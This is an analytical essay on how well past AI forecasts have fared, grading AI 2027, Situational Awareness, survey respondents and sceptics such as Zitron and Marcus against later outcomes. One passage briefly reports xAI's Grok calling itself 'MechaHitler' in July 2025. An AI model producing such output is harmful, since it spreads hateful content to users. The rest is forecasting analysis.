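The comparison with self-driving cars applies to office work in which errors are rare and serious, but not to work that someone can easily check and correct before it does harm, because a crash can't be undone. Self-driving cars also spread slowly because each additional ride at rush hour needs another vehicle, and each new city needs preparation. A company with enough computing power can release a new AI model to millions of customers in an afternoon.

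The promises were late but not false, and how much that difference matters depends on who relied on them. An investor who could wait fourteen years may be pleased. A 50-year-old taxi driver who believed Brin in 2012 and left the trade gave up most of his remaining career to avoid competing with self-driving cars, which were still absent from nearly every American town by the time he would have retired.

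### Earlier predictions of AI

AI researchers have long promised human-level machines. Herbert Simon, a founder of the field, predicted in 1960 that machines would have general superhuman intelligence within a decade, according to *Artificial Intelligence Then and Now* in Communications of the ACM. If every such forecast so far has been premature, people may assume that the current ones are too.

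Armstrong and Sotala made the best-known attempt to study this record. They started with a database of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950 and selected the 95 that gave a date for AI with roughly human abilities. Armstrong reduced each to a single year, taking the midpoint if the forecaster gave a range. The predictions often differed by fifty years, and 36% of them put AI between 16 and 25 years away. That range is convenient for forecasters because it is near enough to make their work seem important and far enough away to protect their careers. Armstrong and Sotala also found little support for the joke that forecasters expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from dying. Only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

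Their most quoted finding, that experts predicted no differently from everyone else, rests on a spreadsheet mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the published data had no column for whether a forecaster was an expert. The two researchers had apparently used a column recording whether a prediction relied on expert authority instead of, say, a model or an argument. Five people, including Kurzweil, therefore appeared as both experts and non-experts. Both researchers agreed that it was an error, and Armstrong sorted the predictions again by who had made them:

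| Group | Share predicting AI in 10–25 years | Share predicting more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on AGI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

The groups are small, but they differ a great deal. This doesn't show that the experts know more, because people who think AGI is close are more likely to go and work on it. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* adds that publishers prefer optimistic forecasts. The database seems to have increased the bias toward optimism by counting a whole 1970s survey as a single prediction, although most of the computer scientists who answered it thought human-level AI was decades away. The record of past expert predictions therefore overrepresents the experts who made the boldest forecasts.

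The reported similarity between failed predictions and the rest is also weak evidence. Only 15 predictions had failed, and these necessarily had early dates, because a forecast for 2050 can't have failed by 2012.

The failures are a good reason to discount a forecaster's confidence, but they say little about when the run of failures will end. Any invention that took a long time to arrive has a history of premature forecasts right up to the moment it works. We can put a rough number on how little the calendar tells us. Laplace's rule of succession, an old formula for cases in which we know only the past record, gives the chance of a first success within the next *m* years, after *n* years of failure, as

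*m* / (*n* + *m* + 1)

The field of AI began in 1956. After 70 years without human-level AI, Laplace's rule of succession gives a 10/81 chance, or about 12%, of getting it in the next ten. The estimate would be the same if AI in 2026 were no better than it was in 1990, so forecasters who can see that it has improved should take that into account.

Armstrong and Sotala argued that breakthroughs needing a new insight are very hard to date. Their example was the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859, and they took its age as a hint that a proof probably wasn't imminent. Laplace's rule would have given about an 8% chance of a proof by 2026, and the hypothesis was proved in November 2026 with the help of AI. One success doesn't refute an 8% forecast, but it is a reason to be wary of treating a problem's age as a sign that its solution is far off.

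Sceptics can be premature too. The Communications of the ACM column argued that language models, which write one word at a time by following patterns in their training text, were unlikely to produce new ideas. They have since produced new ideas in mathematics.

### Using several comparisons at once

A careful forecaster can use several reference classes, weight each by how closely it resembles the question, write down the main difference, and then adjust for what is happening now.

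Suppose she wants the chance that the US will have at least 25% fewer paralegals in 2036 than in 2026. Slow and late cases are the ones people usually cite, so she adds a fast one. Machines make 94% of content moderation decisions on Facebook and 98% on Instagram, according to Works in Progress. All the numbers in the table are invented:

| Comparison | Chance it suggests | Weight | Main difference from paralegals |
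|---|---|---|---|
| Electrification | 10% | 40% | Firms don't need new buildings to use AI |
| Radiology | 5% | 20% | Paralegals have less legal protection |
| Driverless cars | 15% | 20% | A lawyer can correct a draft before it does harm |
| Content moderation | 60% | 20% | Mistakes in legal work cost more |

Multiplying each chance by its weight and adding the results gives 20%, or odds of 1 to 4. Next she considers direct evidence, such as AI's results on legal tasks and the fall in openings for young people in exposed occupations. If she thinks this evidence is three times as likely in a world where paralegal jobs are about to shrink as in one where they aren't, the odds become 3 to 4, or 43%. She shouldn't count any evidence twice, so if she chose content moderation's weight because AI already does well on legal tasks, she should leave those results out of this step.

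Another forecaster might give content moderation no weight and move its share to electrification. The starting figure then falls to 10%, and the same direct evidence raises it to 25%. A forecaster who instead doubles content moderation's original weight, taking the extra from electrification, ends up at 56%. The two forecasters can now see that they disagree about whether legal work resembles content moderation, which is much more useful to argue about than whether AI is "like electricity".

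The weights should also change as evidence arrives. Sarma and colleagues recommend relying on several imperfect signals and deciding in advance which events would force a rethink. Their examples include AI completing software projects that take several weeks on its own and AI doing most of the work of AI research. Either would make electrification a worse guide, because electric motors never helped design the next generation of motors.

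## How the predictions of both sides have turned out

It is too early to judge most of the boldest claims about AI, but people on both sides also made smaller predictions whose outcomes are already known. The fair way to grade these is by their published wording and dates. By that standard, a forecaster who predicted an event for 2025 was wrong if it happened in 2026, and a sceptic who called a company doomed was wrong if it kept growing, even though it might still fail.

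### *AI 2027* at two thirds speed

In February 2026 Kokotajlo and Lifland graded the 2025 predictions in their own scenario, *AI 2027*. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) reports that progress on the things they could measure ran at roughly 65% of the predicted pace. For example, the scenario has an AI company reaching a value of $500 billion in June 2025, about two months after the scenario was published. OpenAI reached that value in October, after about six months, which is roughly a third of the predicted pace.

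They made 15 such comparisons, seven of them about computing power. A plain average would have measured mainly how fast companies were adding chips, so they averaged within each category first and then across the categories. This gave results between 58% and 66%, depending on whether they used means or medians. The mean of all 15 items would have been 75%, and the median 84%. Their choice made their own record look worse, which is some reassurance about their honesty, but the spread shows how much the headline figure depends on weighting.

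OpenAI's annualised revenue (what a company would earn in a year at its current rate) reached about $20 billion, slightly above the story's prediction of $18 billion. Computing power grew mostly as predicted, except that no company seemed to have done a training run much larger than the one for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025. The worst miss was on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real programming problems. The story had the best score rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it rose only to 74.5%, less than a fifth of the predicted gain. AI also sped up AI research less than predicted, largely because the story began with too high an estimate of how much AI was already helping.

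The time horizon is harder to grade because the team had published a graph with an error. METR's 80% time horizon grew 1.04 times as fast as in a typical run of the team's model in which superhuman coders arrive in March 2027, as they do in the story, but only 0.66 times as fast as the curve on the graph. Readers in April 2025 saw the graph, so 0.66 is the fairer score for the published forecast, while 1.04 is more useful for judging the model.

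Even the model's curve looks too steep by late 2026. The same run puts the 80% time horizon at about 120 hours, or three working weeks, by the end of the year. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) thought in October that his own forecast of six hours by then was on track. At one doubling every four months, going from six hours to 120 would take about a year and a half. METR can no longer measure long tasks reliably, so the true figure could be much higher than six hours, but it would have to be twenty times as high to match the model.

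The authors also graded the predictions in the story's prose and found most of them on pace, including assistants that could order a meal online but struggled to attract users, and coding agents that began to change programmers' work. They overestimated the leading company's lead over its rivals, which they had put at three to nine months and which was two months at most. They had also predicted that AI products would cause no more incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024, but in July 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler". The authors call this only a potential counterexample. A footnote in the scenario had excluded behaviour that users deliberately prompted, and users had prompted some of Grok's, but a stricter grader would probably still mark the claim wrong.

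The forecasters used this pace to calculate new dates for the story's events. The story reaches January 2027 after 21 months, counting from its publication. At 65% speed, that would take about 32 months, until December 2027. Superintelligence, which arrives at the end of the story's 2027, would then arrive in mid-2029. Because the forecasters expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, they moved the events of the story's 2027 later still, to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

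### The August regrading

Six months later, the same team's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) put the pace higher, at 70–90% of the story's, with 75% as a working figure. Some of that increase is real. In the story, the largest AI company earns $38 billion a year in September 2026, and by Todd's figures Anthropic was then earning about $65 billion.

Some of the difference comes from a change in what they counted. They removed the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, the period of the SWE-bench miss, and the predictions about computing power for late 2025. Removing them makes sense for judging how fast AI is moving now, but the February figure is a better measure of their predictions for 2025 because it still includes the earlier failures.

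The forecasters acknowledged that some of their predictions for 2026 had been wrong. In a section of the story called "China Wakes Up", the Chinese government merges the country's AI projects by the middle of the year, but they saw no sign of this. The leading company in the story can also protect itself against organised criminals and disloyal employees, a standard that they thought neither Anthropic nor OpenAI met. They did better on how far Chinese models would trail American ones. The gap in the story is about six months, and they measured about four, though they suspected that the real gap was larger.

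*AI 2027*'s biggest error was about public attention to AI, which showed no increase in the survey chosen to measure it. Its authors wondered whether they had picked a bad measure, since AI seemed much more prominent to them than a year earlier. A reader objected that people who work on AI mostly meet others who care about it, and one of the authors accepted that outsiders should normally trust the survey over the team's impressions. Somebody else suggested leaving the item out, because public attention doesn't make AI advance faster. Leaving it out would be reasonable when estimating how fast AI is advancing, but any record of what *AI 2027* got right and wrong should include it.

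FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026) looks instead for parallels between the story and the news. FutureSearch is a forecasting company that contributed to the original timeline forecast, where its predicted dates were the furthest off. The update's best example is hacking. In the story, training an AI to write code also makes it a good hacker, and by January 2027 the leading company keeps its newest model from the public. In April 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious security flaws, and that this ability had emerged from general improvements in coding and reasoning. Anthropic gave the model to only about 40 organisations, nine months earlier than the similar restriction in the story.

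Another of FutureSearch's parallels is much looser. In *AI 2027*, an AI company sidelines "AI safety sympathizers" on its staff in May 2027. FutureSearch matches this with an event in February 2026, when the US defence secretary declared Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused some of the Pentagon's terms. A judge later blocked the move. Both events involve politics and AI safety, but a government punishing a company is different from a company pushing out its employees. Anyone who accepts matches this loose will find many of them in a story this long.

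### Dates that moved later, then earlier

Kokotajlo and Lifland have also kept changing their minds about when AI will be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all intellectual tasks. The medians up to January 2026 come from Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026). The last row is calculated from the shift of about a year and a half that AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports for both men.

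| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| Winter 2024–25 | 2027 | 2032 |
| April 2025 (*AI 2027* published) | 2028 | 2031 |
| Summer 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

Several newspapers reported around January 2026 that the team had pushed back its prediction of AGI in 2027. They got the size of the shift wrong because they compared the team's old single most likely year with its new median. They were right that the forecast had moved later, though. Kokotajlo's median had shifted by about two and a half years in nine months.

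The reversal in April came mostly from new measurements. The team had thought that time horizons were doubling every 5.5 months, but after seeing METR's new results, Kokotajlo changed his estimate to 4 months and Lifland changed his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also cut the 80% time horizon he thought AI needed to automate programming from three years to one, based on his judgement of a single model, Claude Opus 4.6, which had impressed him. At one doubling every four months, that cut alone brings the date forward by about six months.

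When *AI 2027* came out, Kokotajlo's median forecast for AGI was a little over three years away, and a year later it was still that far off. Lifland's went from about six years away to about seven. By August 2026 both men expected AGI slightly sooner than they had in April, so the expected wait had begun to shrink. FutureSearch moved its forecast for superhuman coders only from 2032 to 2031. The authors had moved towards FutureSearch's date during 2025 and then away from it again.

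Since August, the team's forecasts have applied only if AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it down. This makes the forecasts clearer, because the team had not previously agreed on whether to assume this. But it will also make them harder to grade, because if governments do intervene, nobody will be able to say whether the dates were right.

### Two scorecards for *Situational Awareness*

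For *How did Leopold do?* (2026), a member of the Effective Altruism Forum used Claude to check the main claims in Aschenbrenner's essay against the evidence in March 2026, and Google's Gemini to look for mistakes. Dubach (2026), in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, examined the evidence up to 21 May himself. The two reviews broadly agree that Aschenbrenner was right about computing and investment but has mostly been wrong so far about what governments would do.

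Some of Aschenbrenner's technical predictions were impressive. In June 2024 the best model scored about 60% on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, and he expected AI to master it within a generation or two of models. GPT-5 scored 88.4%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 94.3%. He also described how much AI could gain from spending longer on each problem, a few months before OpenAI released its first model built to do that. Dubach adds that careful readers of semiconductor research could have worked out most of the infrastructure forecasts themselves, and he thinks Aschenbrenner's real contribution was to combine them into one account with dates.

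Aschenbrenner thought that the US government would take over the leading AI projects by 2027 or 2028, tighten controls on chip exports and form an alliance of democracies around AGI. The government has loosened export controls instead. It scrapped a major rule limiting chip sales in May 2025, and that December President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell powerful chips to China if the government got 25% of the revenue. The government has not taken over the leading projects or formed the alliance, although the deadlines have not passed.

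Readers disputed several of the grades:

- **Revenue.** Aschenbrenner predicted AI revenue of $100 billion a year by mid-2026, and the March scorecard found $60 billion at best. A commenter replied that being out by less than a factor of two, with months still to go, wasn't bad, and the grader agreed that the mark was harsh. By July OpenAI and Anthropic together had reached $100 billion, according to Todd. The prediction came true almost exactly on time if their combined revenue counts, but not if he meant a single company.
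- **Open models.** He expected freely available models to fall behind while American companies kept their methods secret. They stayed competitive instead, and a commenter with a scorecard of his own had marked this as the clearest miss. He then wondered whether "wrong" was too strong, because some Chinese developers had trained their models on the outputs of American ones.
- **An arms race with China.** The March scorecard said that competition had intensified as predicted. Commenters answered that China was spending far less on AI than the US was, and that its government had discouraged imports of Nvidia's chips, which is odd behaviour in a race.
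- **The Gulf.** Aschenbrenner asked whether anyone would run the Manhattan Project in the United Arab Emirates, and American companies have since begun to build a huge data centre there. Dubach gives him credit for foresight. But he asked the question as a warning, and a warning that something would be foolish isn't a prediction that it will happen.

Dubach concludes that stories with dated events work for processes that follow regular trends, such as the growth of computing power, and fail for those that depend on elections and coalitions. This is plausible, but he based it on a single forecaster whose results he already knew.

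### Schrittwieser's three dates

In September 2025, Schrittwieser made three dated predictions about AI capabilities. He expected models to work on their own for a full eight-hour day by mid-2026, at least one model to match human experts across many industries by the end of 2026, and models to frequently outperform those experts by the end of 2027.

His forecast of a full day's work came true early if a 50% success rate is enough. METR's central estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, was 12 hours, with a range that began at 5.3 hours. At an 80% success rate he was wrong, because the best models did not pass three hours until April. METR's best-known chart uses 50%, so that is probably the fairer standard, but few employers would be happy with an assistant that fails at half of its day-long tasks.

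GDPval is the obvious test of parity with experts. GPT-5.4 won or tied 83% of its comparisons with professionals in March 2026, so his prediction came true nine months early. It was a fairly safe prediction, though, because the best model was already close to parity when he made it. A prediction about vaguer assignments would have been harder to get right.

On GDPval, models already frequently outperform experts, more than a year before his last deadline. But "frequently" is so vague that it is hard to imagine him being wrong. He has been right on both predictions that can be fairly graded so far, though neither was about jobs.

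### What 421 forecasters expected of 2025

The AI Digest, a website that explains AI to the public, ran a survey around the end of 2024 that asked for numbers, and 421 people answered. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, analysed the results with the AI Digest and the AI Futures Project. These were the median forecasts for the end of 2025:

| Question | When the survey opened | Median forecast | Outcome |
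|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks; 1 = human expert) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
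| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

The forecasts of benchmark scores a year ahead were very good, especially on RE-Bench and FrontierMath. The FrontierMath question was easier for people who answered late, because OpenAI's o3 model had raised the record to 24% by the time the survey's organisers updated the starting scores. On Cybench the forecasts were 20 points too low, partly because some forecasters expected companies not to publish scores that made their models look dangerous.

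The survey's respondents underestimated revenue by almost half. The survey's starting figure was several months old, and the true total at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. But many respondents expected revenue to double or triple in a year, and even tripling the correct figure would have given only $19.2 billion. Revenue actually grew nearly fivefold. This counts against Dubach's rule, because revenue was following a fairly regular trend and people who pay close attention to AI still missed it badly.

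The respondents were mostly junior AI professionals, recruited through the AI Digest's newsletter and posts on X. Half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. They were extremely alarmed, yet they underestimated revenue and overestimated public concern.

They also estimated the chance that OpenAI would raise its ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median estimates were 60% for hacking, 65% for autonomy, and 30% for biological and similar weapons, and OpenAI raised all three ratings. The average Brier score is 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% each time. Three questions are too few to prove much, but the results contrast sharply with those for the benchmarks.

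People who expected human-level AI by 2030 did about as well in the survey as those who expected it later, so we can't use a good record of forecasting benchmarks to decide whose date for AGI to believe. Epoch AI gives the example of Lifland and the researcher Ege Erdil, who disagree mainly about what benchmark scores mean for work outside the test. Forecasters who did well one year also didn't reliably do well the next. Cotra came third out of the 421, but her forecast of time horizons for 2026 looked far too low within weeks.

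### Zitron's record

In 2026, Dan Luu, a programmer who writes about technology, reviewed the podcaster Edward Zitron's predictions in *How accurate have Ed Zitron's AI skeptic predictions been?* Luu says he chose Zitron because he had seen no AI sceptic cited more widely. He also says he has no particular financial interest in AI companies, and he has criticised futurists for being too optimistic.

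In a talk in November 2024, Zitron called Meta "kind of a dying company" and said that big technology firms were pushing AI on everyone because they no longer knew how to grow. In the first half of 2026, revenue rose 30% from a year earlier at Meta, 23% at Google's parent Alphabet and 18% at Microsoft. Luu concedes that a company could be dying without having died yet, but the claim that these firms didn't know how to grow was wrong. Luu also faults Zitron's reasoning, because it relied on an outside firm's estimate of Facebook's traffic, while Meta's own figures showed no lasting decline.

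Tsai (2026), in *Ed Zitron’s AI Predictions*, quotes two more of Zitron's predictions from Luu's list. Zitron expected Cursor, the company behind a popular AI programming tool, to sell at a fire-sale price, and thought even $10 billion implausible. It sold in 2026 for $60 billion. Asked when the AI bubble would burst, Zitron answered, "No later than Q2 2026". No collapse had occurred by the end of June. A crash in 2027 would support his view that AI companies are overvalued, but his predicted date would still be wrong.

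The blogger Nick Heer, in *How Accurate Have Ed Zitron’s Predictions Been?*, sums up the result as "one wrong prediction after another". Luu's list excludes statements that were already false when Zitron made them, such as the January 2026 claim that models were basically the same as a year before. Luu also found that most of the later predictions were either impossible to disprove or not yet due, a weakness Shumer's claims share.

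Tsai also quotes a reader who defends Zitron's economic case. The reader expects customers to switch to cheaper open models, so he doubts that OpenAI and Anthropic can earn enough to pay for the computing power they have ordered. He fears a financial crisis if demand falls short. These are serious arguments, and Zitron's bad record doesn't refute them. The companies' revenue has so far grown much faster than the argument suggests, but their largest payments are not yet due.

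Luu chose Zitron for his fame, just as people pick out Shumer for his 80 million views. Both men are poor guides to how well the more careful people on their sides have done. Zitron's incentives also resemble Shumer's, because his podcast and his newsletter, which has more than 80,000 subscribers, both benefit from attention.

### Marcus's record

Gary Marcus has done considerably better than Zitron. In April 2024 Elon Musk guessed that AI would be smarter than any individual human by around the end of 2025. Marcus doubted it and offered to bet a million dollars. Musk didn't reply, and the date passed without such an AI. Musk later made a similar prediction, that AI would do anything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027. Marcus (2026) responded in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* by recalling his first offer and repeating it. He deserves credit for offering to bet on his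 view, although most people would have rejected a forecast as extreme as Musk's.

Marcus was wrong about mathematics. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted rapid progress in the field, and Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy". In September 2026 OpenAI published its AI's computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize problems. By October AI had solved hundreds of other open problems. Many AI researchers had also expected slower progress. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 of them, the median date for AI to solve a problem of that kind was about 2054. Todd, who is far more excited about AI than Marcus, had put the chance of a Millennium solution by the end of 2027 at 7%, which gives a Brier score of 0.86. If "pure fantasy" means a chance near zero, Marcus's score would be slightly worse.

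At the end of 2024 Marcus also set ten challenges for AI to meet by the end of 2027, in discussion with the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage. Ordinary people could do some of them, but only exceptional people could do the others. On 2 September 2026 Marcus judged that AI had solved approximately none. A recount by someone else would be useful, because Marcus was judging his own challenges and did so days before OpenAI published its Millennium solution.

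Marcus was right to doubt an extreme deadline but wrong to rule something out altogether. Two settled predictions are too few to show a pattern, though they fit the ordinary advice that it is much safer to predict something won't happen by next year than to predict it never will.

### Who chooses the questions

Authors who grade their own predictions can pick the ones that turned out well, and even honest authors have to decide what counts as "about right". Kokotajlo and Lifland reduced these problems by publishing a spreadsheet of every numerical prediction with its result. Marcus mentioned his successful doubts about Musk but not Schmidt. That was fair in an article about Musk, but readers who saw only that article would think his record better than it is.

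The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, grades every prediction from the previous year's edition. It counts 33 of its 69 forecasts from 2018 to 2025 as hits, 13 as partly right and 23 as misses, for a hit rate of 48%, or 57% if partial hits count for half. Because the forecasts have no probabilities attached, nobody can say whether 48% is good. It would be excellent if each event had a 10% chance of happening, but poor if each had a 90% chance.

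Counting correct predictions also overstates how much anyone has proved. The predictions by Schrittwieser, the survey's respondents and *AI 2027* all depended largely on models continuing to improve at programming and related work. If that trend had a 50% chance of continuing and ten predictions depended entirely on it, a forecaster who assumed it would continue would have a 50% chance of getting all ten right. If the ten predictions were independent, each with a 50% chance of being right, the chance of getting them all right would be one in 1,024.

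### Capability, revenue and society

In October 2026, Todd compared many kinds of forecasters, including a panel he had joined of experts, superforecasters and members of the public. He found that almost everyone had expected AI to improve more slowly than it did, and that superforecasters and the public had underestimated its pace the most. The leaders of AI companies were usually slightly too optimistic. In his view, someone who expected what they promised within six months to take six to eighteen months would have done pretty well.

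His results and the ones above suggest that the direction of the errors depends on the subject:

| Subject | Forecast | Outcome | Forecast was |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, end of 2026 | Todd: 32% | 94% by September | Too low |
| 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | Most of the panel: 3 hours | Reached in April | Too low |
| SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | *AI 2027*: 85% | 74.5% | Too high |
| Largest AI company's annualised revenue, September 2026 | *AI 2027*: $38 billion | About $65 billion | Too low |
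| OpenAI and Anthropic's annualised revenue, end of 2026 | Superforecasters: $90 billion | $100 billion by July | Too low |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | Most forecasters: 4% | 5.7% | Too low |
| Americans naming technology as the top problem, end of 2025 | AI Digest survey: 2% | About 0.6% | Too high |
| China merges its AI projects, mid-2026 | *AI 2027*: yes | No sign of it | Too early |

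Forecasts of AI capability have been wrong in both directions, but since early 2025 most of the larger errors have been underestimates. Todd attributes his own errors to expecting progress to slow towards its pre-2024 pace and to misreading benchmark scores near zero, where a rise from 2% to 4% can represent as much progress as one from 10% to 20%.

Nearly all revenue forecasts were too low. The main exception is Todd's median forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies at the end of 2026, which he now thinks may be too high. The sceptics did worst on revenue, because Zitron's case depended on AI companies failing to find customers.

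Forecasters usually predicted public and government reactions too early, including alarm among voters and national projects in China and the United States. Most of the forecasters Todd studied correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now.

AI revenue has beaten almost every forecast, while employment has hardly moved. Both can happen because revenue of $100 billion a year, from customers all over the world, is less than 1% of what American employers alone pay in wages. Companies can spend that much on AI without dismissing anybody, so fast-growing revenue is good evidence that customers find AI useful but very weak evidence that it is replacing workers.
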